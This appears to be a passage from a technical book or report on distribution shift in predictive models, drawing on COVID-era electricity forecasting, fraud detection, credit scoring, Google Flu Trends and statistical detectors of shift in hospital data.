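The Italian correction was most useful at the start. On the first two days its typical error was 1,984 megawatts, against 2,674 for the Kalman filter with a break and 3,005 for the unchanged model. But Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the corrected model's error was nearly double the unchanged model's. A correction borrowed from elsewhere needs to be time-limited or replaced using local data. When the researchers kept adjusting the corrected model with French data, its error in the later period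 was only 1.72%.

Combining the methods gave the best result in both lockdown periods. An algorithm averaged a dozen forecasts, giving more weight to those that had recently improved the average. This avoids having to choose between short and long memory, since the weights can move towards a fast method when habits change and back towards a slow one when they settle. Including the crude forecast that treated every day as a Saturday cut the combination's error in the first month from 3.01% to 2.54%, but made it slightly larger in the later period. Although that forecast was worse than the unchanged model in every period, it helped in the first month because it predicted too little demand while the others predicted too much.

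These results were measured on public data, so they are the strongest evidence here that an adaptive model can follow a sudden change in habits. They probably overstate what EDF would have gained in practice. EDF's experts were already correcting the forecasts by hand during the lockdown, but the study compares the new methods with the uncorrected model. Every method also used temperatures observed later instead of weather forecasts, so real errors would have been somewhat larger.

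### Honest purchases and card fraud

A bank checks a card payment by comparing it with what honest customers usually do, and in spring 2020 many honest customers behaved unusually. Featurespace, which sells fraud detection to banks and insurers, said it had revised its models to allow for surges in purchases of goods such as power tools and gardening supplies, which used to trigger alerts.

Even a slight rise in the share of honest payments flagged matters because fraud is so rare. Suppose a model screens a million payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and catches 600 of the frauds while flagging 0.1% of the honest payments. It raises about 1,000 false alarms, so 38% of its alerts are correct. If new shopping habits raise the share of honest payments it flags to 0.3%, false alarms rise to about 3,000 and only 17% of alerts are correct. Specificity has fallen only from 99.9% to 99.7%, but three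 times as many customers have had an honest payment questioned.

In *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection*, Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy fraud detection lost on online card payments recorded by a major French bank. They trained LightGBM, which builds a series of decision trees much as XGBoost does, on three-quarters of the payments from 2018 and 2019. They then tested it on the remaining quarter and on payments from 2020 and 2021, separately for two countries.

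| | 2018–2019 | 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, country A | 0.900 | 0.665 |
| AUROC, country B | 0.935 | 0.755 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve, country A | 0.187 | 0.003 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve, country B | 0.348 | 0.027 |

The AUROC fell by about 0.2 in both countries. The area under the precision-recall curve fell to a level that is low even for an outcome this rare. The chance-level area equals the fraud rate, which the bank keeps secret, but other methods in the study that ranked payments hardly better than chance had areas of about 0.002 in country A and 0.007 in country B. Measured against those areas, LightGBM fell from roughly 100 times chance to twice chance in country A, and from about 50 times to four times in country B.

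The pandemic doesn't explain the whole drop in AUROC. Fraudsters change their methods in any two-year period, and the model's newest training data were two years old by the end of the test. The payments from each pair of years also came from separate datasets that the researchers merged, so differences in how the bank recorded them may have contributed. The earlier test used payments from the same months as the training data, which are easier to classify than later payments even when no major event occurs in between. The AUROC would fall whether legitimate payments had begun to look fraudulent or frauds had begun to look legitimate, so the results don't show which happened.

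The study also tested anomaly detectors, which learn only what honest payments look like and flag whatever doesn't fit. In theory they should cope better with new kinds of fraud, but only if honest customers keep behaving the same way, and in 2020 they didn't. Some detectors kept nearly the same AUROC, such as one that scored 0.622 before and 0.625 after in country A, but their AUROC was already low. LightGBM's AUROC fell but remained higher than the detectors' in both countries. Thimonier and colleagues recommend retraining LightGBM on newer data, although they did not test how much of the loss that would recover.

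Retraining is slower for fraud than for groceries or electricity because a bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until the cardholder reads a statement and complains, whereas shoppers notice immediately when toilet paper is out of stock.

### Payment holidays and missing defaults

Lenders wait longer still, because a borrower can take months or years to default. In 2020 governments and banks let many borrowers pause their payments (known as a payment holiday or forbearance). In the United States, credit reports showed these borrowers as if they were still paying. Surane reported in *Fed: Almighty credit score isn't as reliable POST-COVID* that, in a Federal Reserve analysis, the credit scores of homeowners with paused mortgages rose by an average of 14 points during the pandemic, compared with 7 for other borrowers.

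A clean payment history therefore became a weaker sign that a borrower would repay. Suppose that 2% of borrowers with no missed payments normally default in the following year. A lender has 1,000 such borrowers, but 100 of them have clean records only because they are on a payment holiday, and 15% of those will default once it ends. The two groups' payment histories look the same, so the lender's model predicts 20 defaults, but 33 occur.

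Sources disagree about how much of the rise in credit scores came from forbearance. A Federal Reserve note (2021) largely attributes borrowers' faster movement out of the riskiest group to forbearance, and describes recent payment history as a less reliable signal as a result. Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*, argue that scores rose mainly because people, especially those with the lowest scores, used less of their credit card limits. In their account, forbearance mostly protected individual borrowers from severe penalties. The 7-point rise among people without forbearance supports the idea of a broader cause.

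The dispute matters for a lender's model because a borrower whose missed payments are recorded as made has become no safer, so the model's prediction will be wrong. A borrower who has paid down a card may really have become safer, at least until they start spending again, and the model can treat the lower balance as it always has.

The best count of UK banks whose models were affected comes from a Bank of England survey in August 2020. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, report answers from 26 banks that held about 88% of the country's bank assets. Around 35%, or about nine banks, said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine learning models. Bholat and colleagues think the likely reason was large movements in the economy, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, which meant banks had to recalibrate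 both machine learning and traditional models.

The survey recorded banks' opinions of how large the effect was, but not how much accuracy they had lost or in which models. The questionnaire did not ask for causes, so the explanation is the researchers' own. In August, borrowers on payment holidays had also not yet had much chance to default, so a bank could have believed its credit models were fine when they weren't. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) called for more continuous monitoring in place of one-off tests, but monitoring accuracy is of limited use until the outcomes are known.

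Banks used expert judgement to adjust their models' loss estimates. The Bank of England told them to do this in feedback on auditors' reports from 2020, because economic conditions were outside the range for which the models had been calibrated. It accepted that better models would take time and need more real data. In a later round of feedback, it calculated that by June 2021 these adjustments were raising the losses that banks' models predicted by around 21% on average. At that rate, a bank whose models predicted losses of £100 million would have set aside about £121 million. The size of the adjustment reflects how little the banks trusted their models, and later losses could have shown either estimate to be wrong.

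### Credit models in 2025 and 2026

Five years after the lockdowns, British banks were still rebuilding these models. The law firm A&O Shearman's *UK PRA issues Dear CFO letter on IFRS 9 expected credit losses* (2025) summarizes a review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm. The regulator found that the risk of model error was still elevated and that the factors behind credit risk differed from those existing models were built to capture. It also found that banks were making progress on plans to redevelop their models, which would take several years.

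*Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) gives some measured evidence on whether credit predictions have become more robust. It tests a newer kind of model on American mortgages from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy home loans from lenders. The model condenses a borrower's history into a running score. Each month it multiplies the old score by a number α between 0 and 1 and adds an amount based on the newest information, such as a late payment. A late payment from six months ago keeps 53% of its original weight if α is 0.9, but only 12% if α is 0.7.

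Tan let two public economic series change α and some of the model's other settings, so that the model could weigh a borrower's past differently in good times and bad. This resembles a forgetting factor that changes with the economy. The model was trained on loans made in a boom and then predicted defaults among loans exposed to a crisis, when the default rate was seven times as high.

Using two economic series to adjust the model's memory raised the AUROC on crisis loans by 0.015 to 0.021 at Fannie Mae and by 0.006 to 0.013 at Freddie Mac. Giving a model the same series as ordinary inputs made its predictions worse. Tan attributes the gain to better estimates of the relative risk of different groups of loans. Ordinary recalibration could provide these estimates only after the defaults had occurred.

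On loans made in 2020 and 2021, the gain at Fannie Mae was a quarter to a third as large as in the earlier crisis, and at Freddie Mac only one of two comparisons showed a clear benefit. These small gains are uncertain because forbearance had distorted the record of who defaulted, so a model retrained on those years could learn to treat borrowers who stopped paying as safe.

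## Google Flu Trends and the effect of epidemics on web searches

Epidemics also change what people search for online. Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, estimated the amount of flu-like illness in the United States from Google searches. Its estimates were badly wrong twice in its first five years.

The CDC already tracked flu-like illness through doctors' offices and clinics, which report each week what share of their visits involve a fever with a cough or sore throat. The CDC publishes these figures one to two weeks late. Google's estimates ran about a day behind, so they could have given health officials earlier notice of an outbreak.

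### How Google chose 45 searches out of 50 million

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues describe the original model in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). They counted how often Americans entered each of the 50 million most common searches in each week from 2003 to 2008. They divided each count by the total number of searches in the same place and week, so that growth in Google use would not look like an epidemic.

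The model has a single input, Q(t), the share of searches in week t that relate to flu. From this it estimates I(t), the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness:

logit(I(t)) = α × logit(Q(t)) + ε

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), α is a number fitted to past data, and ε is the error. If α were 1, doubling the odds that a search is related to flu would double the estimated odds that a visit is, and an estimate of 2% would rise to 3.9%. The estimate rises by the same amount whether the extra searches come from sick people or from healthy people who have read about flu.

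A program chose the searches without using their meaning. It tried each of the 50 million searches alone as Q(t) in nine regions, fitting the model to 96 weeks of data and checking it on another 32, with four different splits. It then ranked the searches by how well their estimates correlated with the CDC's figures. The sum of the top 45 gave the best fit on weeks not used for fitting. All 45 related to illness, such as flu complications, cold remedies and symptoms. Of the next 55, 19 had nothing to do with flu, including searches about high school basketball, which is played during flu season.

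In the training data, the correlation between the estimates and the CDC's figures averaged 0.90 across the nine regions. In 42 later weeks not used to build the model, it averaged 0.97. This was a proper external validation, but it covered only another ordinary flu season. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that panic among healthy people could inflate the estimates in a pandemic, and that a recall of a popular cold remedy could cause a false alert.

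### Too low in 2009 and too high in 2013

In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) compared Google's estimates with official figures over ten years. The table gives the highest weekly figure from each source during the two failures.

| | Official figure | Google's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, spring 2009 | 2.7% | 1.5% |
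| New York City, spring 2009 | 14.3% | 1.4% |
| United States, 2012–13 | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| New York City, 2012–13 | 5.9% | 12.7% |

The New York comparison is rougher, because the city's figures are shares of emergency department visits and Google's 2009 estimate covers the whole state.

In spring 2009, a new H1N1 virus, known as swine flu, caused a first wave of illness in the United States. Olson and colleagues measured excess illness by adding up how far each week's figure rose above the level expected without an epidemic. Google's estimates showed only 3% of the excess illness in the national wave. In 2012–13, Google's estimates showed 2.7 times as much excess illness as the official figures and placed the national peak three weeks late.

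The correlations barely reflected either failure. Olson and colleagues found that the squared correlation with the national figures was 0.91 in the spring wave and 0.90 in 2012–13. Like the AUROC, correlation ignores the size of the numbers. If the official figures are 2%, 4% and 6% and the estimates are 1.0%, 1.1% and 1.2%, the correlation is perfect.

In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) found a correlation of only 0.29 for the first wave. They left out the two weeks with the heaviest news coverage, and one of those weeks had a spike in doctor visits, which may explain much of the disagreement.

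### What people searched for during the pandemic

Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, had access to the model's searches. Searches for complications of flu, including the misspelling "pnumonia", made up 42% of the original model's search volume. During the pandemic, people searched for bronchitis and pneumonia less than expected from the number of doctor visits. An estimate based only on the search "symptoms of flu" continued to follow the official figures closely.

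This is concept shift, since the same volume of searches now went with more reported illness. Cook and colleagues suggest several causes but could not separate them. People may search differently when they catch flu in warm weather. Some people with mild symptoms also seem to have gone to the doctor more readily in the first weeks, which would raise the official figure even if no more people were ill.

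Google replaced the model on 24 September 2009 with one trained on data that included the first wave. The new model used about 160 searches, only 11 of them from the old one. Flu symptoms made up 69% of its search volume, up from 8% in the old model, while complications and their symptoms fell from 48% to 17%. In the second wave, the new model's typical error was 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the old model. The old model's error had risen from 0.8 points in the first wave, although its correlation had recovered to 0.92.

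The revision may have made the estimates more vulnerable to news coverage. The share of searches in the model that contained the word "flu" rose from 14% to 72%, and someone who has just read about a flu outbreak seems more likely to search for "flu" than for "bronchitis". Google has not published the data needed to test this.

### Three explanations for the overestimate

For the week beginning 13 January 2013, Google Flu Trends estimated 10.56%, while the CDC's figure was 4.52%. *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013), the company's own account, reports these figures and attributes the error to news coverage of a severe flu season, which led worried people to search Google. The system removed sudden jumps in searches, but its designers had expected them to last three to seven days, not a whole season.

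There is some direct evidence that news can increase the searches the model relied on. When the New York Times printed one of them as an example in 2008, traffic on that search rose immediately. For 2012–13, Copeland and colleagues plot news volume against the model's error and report a long surge in several flu-related searches. They call the link to worried readers a hypothesis, and the chart can't show who was searching.

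*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) points out that Google's flu estimates were already too high before the media coverage that Google blamed. They were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011, and more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season.

Lazer and colleagues suspect that changes to Google's search engine contributed to the model's errors. In June 2011 Google began suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 it began listing possible diagnoses when people searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Suppose 1,000 people with flu each make one search, and 300 of them then click on a suggested search about flu treatments. The model counts 1,300 searches instead of 1,000, though no more people are ill. This too is concept shift, and it resembles a change in how a hospital records its patients.

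The timing of the suggestions fits this explanation, and searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold rose and fell with Google's errors. But worried healthy people might make the same searches, so this pattern doesn't show whether the suggestions or worry caused the errors. Outsiders also couldn't check whether the suggestions had affected the model's search terms, because Google kept those terms secret.

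*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) adds that the model had performed well during heavy news coverage of bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. The bird flu example is weak evidence, because Google had fitted the 2009 model to data from those years and would have tended to reject searches that jumped with the news. Autumn 2009 is a fairer test, since most of it came after the training data ended. The model's estimate peaked at 7.1% that autumn, close to the official 7.7%.

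Google's own figures allow a rough check of whether news coverage caused the overestimates. Over five weeks from 23 December 2012, the model's estimates were too high by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Copeland and colleagues report that the same model, retrained on data from 2003 to 2012, would have been too high by 2.4 points. Nearly all of those data came from before that winter's news coverage, so the coverage is unlikely to explain the roughly half of the error that retraining removed, though it could explain much of the rest.

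A different criticism applies mainly to the original model. Lazer and colleagues call it "part flu detector, part winter detector", because a search can match past flu seasons just by being common in winter. Such a search would no longer track flu when flu arrived in spring. This would be a concept shift caused by a shortcut like the hospital markers on X-rays. The basketball searches show that such matches were easy to find, and the missed spring wave is consistent with this explanation.

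However, Lazer and colleagues go too far in saying that Google's developers removed the basketball searches by hand. The program excluded them when it set the cutoff at 45 queries, which gave the best fit. Searches for bronchitis remained too low in the autumn wave, so the season can't fully explain the 2009 errors. It also doesn't readily explain the errors in 2012–13, when the estimates were far too high in midwinter.

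### A forecast from old official figures

Without Google's estimate, health officials could still have estimated flu levels for the current week by projecting from the CDC's earlier reports. Lazer and colleagues tested a simple forecast based on these reports and the time of year. They also tested a model that combined the reports with Google's estimate and Google's recent errors. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

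| | Before the 2013 revision | 2013–14 season |
|---|---|---|
| Google's estimate | 0.486 | 0.211 |
| Earlier CDC reports and time of year | 0.311 | 0.233 |
| Combined model | 0.232 | 0.085 |

Before the revision, the simple forecast had about a third less error than Google's estimate, even though its newest data were two weeks old. The combined model had even less error, so the searches contained information that the old reports lacked.

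The combined model works because Google's errors lasted for weeks. Suppose Google's estimate for this week is 9%, and the latest CDC report shows that its estimate two weeks ago was 3 points too high. If 80% of an error usually remains after two weeks, subtracting 2.4 points gives a better estimate of 6.6%. This would correct the error without anyone needing to know whether news coverage or search suggestions caused it.

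Google had not used this correction. Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google updated its models every year, but Copeland and colleagues said in 2013 that it had not, because the 2009 model had performed well.

For the 2013–14 season, Google reduced the influence of searches that rose with news coverage. It also adopted the elastic net, a form of regression that gives each search its own weight and shrinks the weights to limit overfitting. On the five weeks of 2012–13, it would have had an average error of 1.1 points, though Google already knew the official figures for those weeks when it chose the method. In 2013–14, the estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and their peak was about 30% too high. The differences in the table's right-hand column are not statistically significant, because it covers only about 30 weeks.

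### How much of the error was avoidable

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that earlier studies were unfair to compare Google's estimates with final official figures. The CDC's first figure for a week is incomplete because some clinics report late, and officials have to act before the final figure is available.

They corrected Google's estimates with a random forest that used Google's newest estimate, plus the official figures and Google's estimates from the previous three weeks. For each week, they trained it only on data that would have been available at the time. In 2012–13, the correction reduced the mean squared error by 89%, from 5.753 to 0.617 (the figure in the paper's abstract is 80%). The typical error fell from about 2.4 percentage points to 0.8. Across the other four seasons, the mean squared error fell by 44%.

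Kandula and Shaman also claim that the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's own first figures, but their results don't clearly support this. In one table, the CDC's first figures have a mean squared error of 0.083 in 2013–14 and 0.119 in 2014–15, compared with 0.221 and 0.268 for the corrected estimates. Another table gives much larger errors for the official data, close to those of a forecast made one week ahead. The corrected estimates seem to have been more accurate than a forecast available at the same time, but less accurate than the official figure released a week later. That would still make them useful, and adding them to forecasts of the next one to four weeks reduced the mean squared error from 0.761 to 0.605.

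Other researchers found that regular updating helped. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* describes a model that keeps relearning how doctor visits relate to Google's estimates and to earlier visits, much as the French electricity forecasts did. Including Google's estimates reduced its average error by 16% to 53%, depending on the length of the training window. Santillana and colleagues (2014) went further with a model that selected new searches each week as CDC data arrived.

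Google later included CDC data in its own model, as Medical Economics reported. Kandula and Shaman found that this last version, introduced in August 2014, was not markedly better than the earlier ones. Google stopped publishing estimates in August 2015 and gave researchers access to search data instead. Kandula and Shaman used such data in the severe flu seasons of 2017–18 and 2018–19, and report no large errors in their estimates.

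### Flu searches and COVID-19

COVID-19 made flu searches harder to interpret. It can cause a fever and a cough, so many COVID-19 patients meet the CDC's definition of flu-like illness. A model could therefore correctly estimate the share of visits for flu-like illness and still be a poor measure of how much influenza is circulating.

Interest in a new disease can also distort the data without changing how many people search for flu. *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* explains that Google Trends, a public tool, reports searches for a topic as a share of all searches, as Google Flu Trends did. Suppose 1,000 of every million searches relate to flu. If people then make another 100,000 searches about COVID-19, flu's share falls from 0.10% to 0.09%.

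Google had chosen its flu searches by comparing them with several years of doctor visits. Researchers could not use the same method to track COVID-19 in early 2020 because no such record existed for the new disease.

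## Detecting a shift before the outcomes are known

Hospitals have a milder version of this problem with their newest patients, whose data have arrived but whose outcomes aren't yet known. A hospital learns within a day or so whether it admitted someone, but it has to wait two weeks to check a prediction of whether a patient will die within that time.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates the effect of such a delay over about 33 days, using a mental-health model that predicts whether a person will eventually seek treatment. When outcomes took a week to arrive, an alarm based on the model's precision (its positive predictive value) sounded several days late. When they took a month, the alarm never sounded within the simulated period, since nearly all the outcomes were still missing.

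Hospitals never learn some outcomes. The Toronto records in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* include deaths in hospital but not deaths after discharge. Even known outcomes can mislead if the patients a hospital checks don't match the patients it now treats. Suppose a hospital tests its model each month on 90 men and 10 women, the mix it used to treat, and the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women. The measured error rate is 9.2%. If nine in ten patients are now women, the true rate is 18.8%, but the test still gives 9.2%. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to argue that hospitals should monitor the model's inputs even when they have outcomes.

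### Testing one input at a time

A shift detector compares a sample of old patients with a sample of new ones. It calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the p-value is below 5%.

For a number such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the cut-off at which the two samples differ most. If 40% of earlier patients and 30% of new ones are under 50, and no other age gives a larger gap, the test statistic is 0.10. With 100 patients in each sample, the gap would have to exceed about 0.19 to raise an alarm, so this one could easily be chance. With 500 in each, the threshold falls to about 0.086, so the same gap would raise an alarm. For categories such as the main complaint, a chi-squared test compares the counts.

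Testing many inputs produces false alarms. The Toronto model has 91 inputs, and if they were independent, testing each at the 5% level would give a 99% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so an input counts as shifted only if its p-value is below about 0.05%. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes real changes harder to detect. The population stability index from the Perth study is also calculated for one input at a time, but it measures the size of a change rather than testing whether chance could explain it.

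### Comparing all the inputs together

Testing each input separately misses changes in how the inputs combine. For example, suppose half of a hospital's old patients had both a fever and a fast pulse, and the other half had neither. Among the new patients, half have only a fever and half have only a fast pulse. Each sign is still present in half of the patients, so the separate tests detect no shift, even though no new patient has the same combination of signs as any old one.

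Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can find this change because it compares whole patients. It needs a measure of similarity between two patients a and b, such as

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between their inputs and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical patients have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0. For m old patients x and n new patients z,

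MMD² = [1 / m(m − 1)] Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) + [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ_{i≠j} k(z_i, z_j) − [2 / mn] Σ_{i,j} k(x_i, z_j)

This is the average similarity between two old patients, plus the average similarity between two new patients, minus twice the average similarity between an old and a new patient. If the two groups have the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is near zero.

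If each sign in the example is coded as 0 or 1 and σ is 1, two patients who differ in one sign have a similarity of 0.37, and two who differ in both have 0.14. Half of the pairs of old patients match exactly and half differ in both signs, so their average similarity is 0.57. The same is true of the new patients. An old and a new patient always differ in exactly one sign, so their similarity is 0.37. The MMD² is 0.57 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.37, or 0.40.

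To test whether a value of MMD² is larger than chance would produce, one pools the two groups, splits the patients at random into two new groups of the same sizes, and recalculates MMD². If fewer than 5% of several hundred random splits give a value as large as the original, the detector raises an alarm. The drawback is the number of pairs of patients to compare, which is about 200 million with 10,000 patients in each group.

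### A classifier that separates old patients from new

The domain classifier compares old and new patients by trying to predict which group each patient belongs to. An analyst labels every old patient 0 and every new patient 1, trains a model on half of them, and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the model should do no better than chance. Suppose the test half contains 500 old and 500 new patients and the classifier gets 540 of them right. Chance would give about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16, so a result this good would occur by luck less than 1% of the time. The same accuracy on a test set of only 100 patients could easily be luck.

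The Perth researchers' domain classifier had an AUROC of 0.701. This means that, for a random visit from 2016–17 and another from 2018–23, there is a 70% chance that the classifier gives the later one a higher score for being new. With almost 590,000 visits, even an AUROC of 0.51 would have been highly statistically significant, so the size of the AUROC matters more than its significance.

A change in a single field could produce the same figure. Suppose 40% of the later visits have a complaint code that did not exist in 2016–17, and nothing else has changed. The classifier ranks those visits above every old one and ranks the rest at random, so its AUROC is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.70. Many small changes in age, complaints and repeat visits could also add up to 0.70. A table that translates the new code would fix the first case, but the second might require retraining.

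The figure also doesn't show when the change happened, because it pools six years. To track the change over time, Williams and colleagues summarized the inputs with a few combinations that captured most of the variation in the training years, then measured how badly later visits could be rebuilt from those combinations. This reconstruction error rose over time, so the relationships between the inputs were gradually moving away from those in the training years. Neither measure shows that the shift did harm, and the unchanged model's average AUROC was higher in the later years than in training.

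A domain classifier scores how much each patient looks like the new patients, but the score depends on whatever best separates the two datasets. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking external validation for the target population* that this score doesn't measure how closely a patient resembles the old ones. They prefer an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress patient data into a few numbers and rebuild them. An autoencoder trained on old patients rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, so its error measures how unusual a patient is. The source hospital can train the autoencoder once and share it without sharing any records, whereas a domain classifier needs both hospitals' data for every comparison.

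### How many cases the tests need

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared many detectors on the same shifts. They used two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They created the shifts by adding noise to the new images, rotating and zooming them, removing some of the images in one class, or making tiny changes designed to fool the model.

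An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so most of the detectors first reduced it to a few numbers. One way is to use the outputs of the model already in use, here the predicted probability of each class. The table shows the share of simulated shifts that some of the detectors found, by number of new images.

| What the detector compares | Test | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
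| The model's outputs | One per output, corrected | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | One per pixel, corrected | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Codes from an untrained autoencoder | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| The model's outputs | MMD | 16% | 35% | 50% | – |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| Old or new, by domain classifier | Accuracy against chance | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Separate tests on the model's own outputs were the best overall at detecting shift. This is convenient for hospitals, because a model that already scores patients produces all the data these tests need. The domain classifier did poorly with 100 images or fewer, because it needs half of them for training.

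The averages combine shifts with very different detection rates. Using the model's outputs, the researchers detected a moderate rotation, zoom or displacement in 67% of trials with 100 images and in all trials with 10,000. They detected faint noise in only 10% of trials, even with 10,000 images. Removing images from one class, a prevalence shift, was also hard to detect. They detected it in 7% of trials with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. Some of these shifts were tiny, because removing a tenth of the images in one of ten classes reduces that class's share only from 10% to about 9%.

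A model's outputs can reveal a prevalence shift because cases and non-cases receive different scores. The outputs can also be used to estimate the new prevalence. If a model with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% flags 11% of patients, the prevalence is (0.11 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), or 2%. This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity have not changed. That is true in a pure prevalence shift, but nobody can confirm it without outcomes.

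### Seven hospitals in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* applied these methods to the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to August 2020. Its neural network processes laboratory results, transfusions, imaging reports and administrative data day by day to predict whether a patient will die in hospital within the next two weeks.

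The researchers first tried several detectors on artificial shifts and chose MMD on the model's outputs. That combination was among the weaker ones in *Failing Loudly*, so the best detector for images is not necessarily the best for patient records. For each real comparison, they trained a model on the source patients, fitted the detector to 10,000 of those patients, and tested it on held-out source patients and on target patients.

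The detector found no shift between men and women. It found shifts for patients who came from nursing homes or other hospitals, and for groups under 65, with larger shifts in younger groups. It also found a shift when a model moved from community hospitals to academic ones, but not in the opposite direction. MMD gives the same distance whichever group comes first, so the difference probably comes from the models. A model trained at community hospitals produces different outputs from one trained at academic hospitals, and the detector can pick up only shifts that appear in those outputs.

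Whether the move to academic hospitals hurt predictive performance depends on the measure. Among patients aged 65 or older, the AUROC fell by 0.05. Among younger patients, it rose by 0.07, but the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.26. The changes in D-dimer and BNP testing at one hospital were more clearly harmful, and the AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The paper is inconsistent about which of the two tests changed in 2015 and which changed later, which makes it hard to judge how quickly the detector responded.

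The detector found no shift when the researchers compared the whole pandemic with the years before. It found the April 2020 shift only when they used a 14-day window and moved it forward one day at a time. Shortening the window keeps a brief disruption from being diluted by weeks of more normal data, but leaves fewer patients to compare. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off in satellite images, where larger windows made shifts easier to detect.

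Testing every day also produces false alarms. March 2019 to August 2020 spans 550 days, and a daily test at the 1% level would raise an alarm on five or six of them on average even if nothing changed. Consecutive 14-day windows share most of their patients, so these false alarms would tend to occur several days in a row and look like real events.

In the study, each alarm could trigger an update of the model. The researchers report that this worked better than updating at fixed intervals, and that the best version trained on the latest 60 days of data, partly to allow for outcomes that arrived late. Longer training periods made the model forget what it had learned before. The size of the benefit is uncertain. The reported gain of 0.44 in AUROC is implausible, as the pandemic section explained, and the researchers seem to have chosen the settings on the same 18 months of data that they used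 to measure the gain. The detector can sound an alarm before outcomes are known, but the model can't be updated until they arrive.

### Chest X-rays in Mississauga

Kore and colleagues compared three shift detectors with simply tracking a model's performance, using 239,235 chest X-rays from 2016 to 2020. The model looks for 14 findings, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. One detector used an autoencoder's summary of each image, another used the model's 14 outputs, and a third combined the two. All three measured shift with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

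The natural experiment with COVID-19 compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between them. The combined detector raised a late alarm both at the start of the first wave, when the average AUROC hardly changed, and at its end. It detected the end because the reference period moved forward with the calendar, so a return to normal also counted as a change. However, a moving reference can hide slow drift. If the share of patients over 80 rises by 0.3 percentage points a month, periods two months apart differ by only 0.6 points, but the total change after five years is 18 points.

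The researchers then created shifts of known size by replacing part of the new sample with patients from a single group, using 4,000 images in each of the two samples. The combined detector picked up the shift when 5% of the new sample was replaced with patients aged 18 to 35, but it took 30% for patients over 65. This difference makes more sense when you look at how much each group's share changed. Young adults normally make up 6% of the patients, so the 5% replacement nearly doubles their share, to 11%. People over 65 make up 62%, and the 30% replacement raises their share only to 73%. Rarity doesn't explain everything, though, because the detectors picked up extra inpatients (57% of the total) more easily than extra outpatients (19%).

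Sample size mattered as much. When the researchers added men, 500 images were never enough to detect the change. With 4,000 images, the detector found it once images of men had replaced 40% of the sample, which would raise the share of men from half to 70%. This hospital group contributed about 130 usable images a day, so it would need a month to collect 4,000, and a hospital a tenth of its size would need ten months.

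Kore and colleagues correctly conclude that performance is a poor proxy for data drift. But a hospital cares about drift mainly because it may damage performance. If the AUROC stays the same, the shift may have been harmless, and in that case the performance figures were more useful than a measure of drift.

The flat AUROC is not fully reliable. It averaged 14 findings, none of which was COVID-19, and a program had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, whose wording could also have changed. In the artificial shifts between hospital sites, the average scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for single findings changed more but were also noisier. A hospital that monitored all 14 findings separately would again have to correct for multiple testing.

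### Alarms about harmless changes

The more data a detector has, the smaller the change it can find. With 50,000 patients in each sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects a gap of 0.9 percentage points between the two cumulative distributions, and no hospital's patients stay that constant. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift even between the official training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers had treated as a random split. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. The shift was far larger than chance would explain, but it did not harm the model.

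Clalit Health Services, a large Israeli health organization, uses a model to choose which chronic patients nurses should follow up first. In mid-2023 its monitoring system found a shift in the results of a blood test for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged cells. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) presents the case as a success for monitoring, but also says that this input had little importance in the model. The shift was real, but the patients' priorities would have been much the same if the system had missed it.

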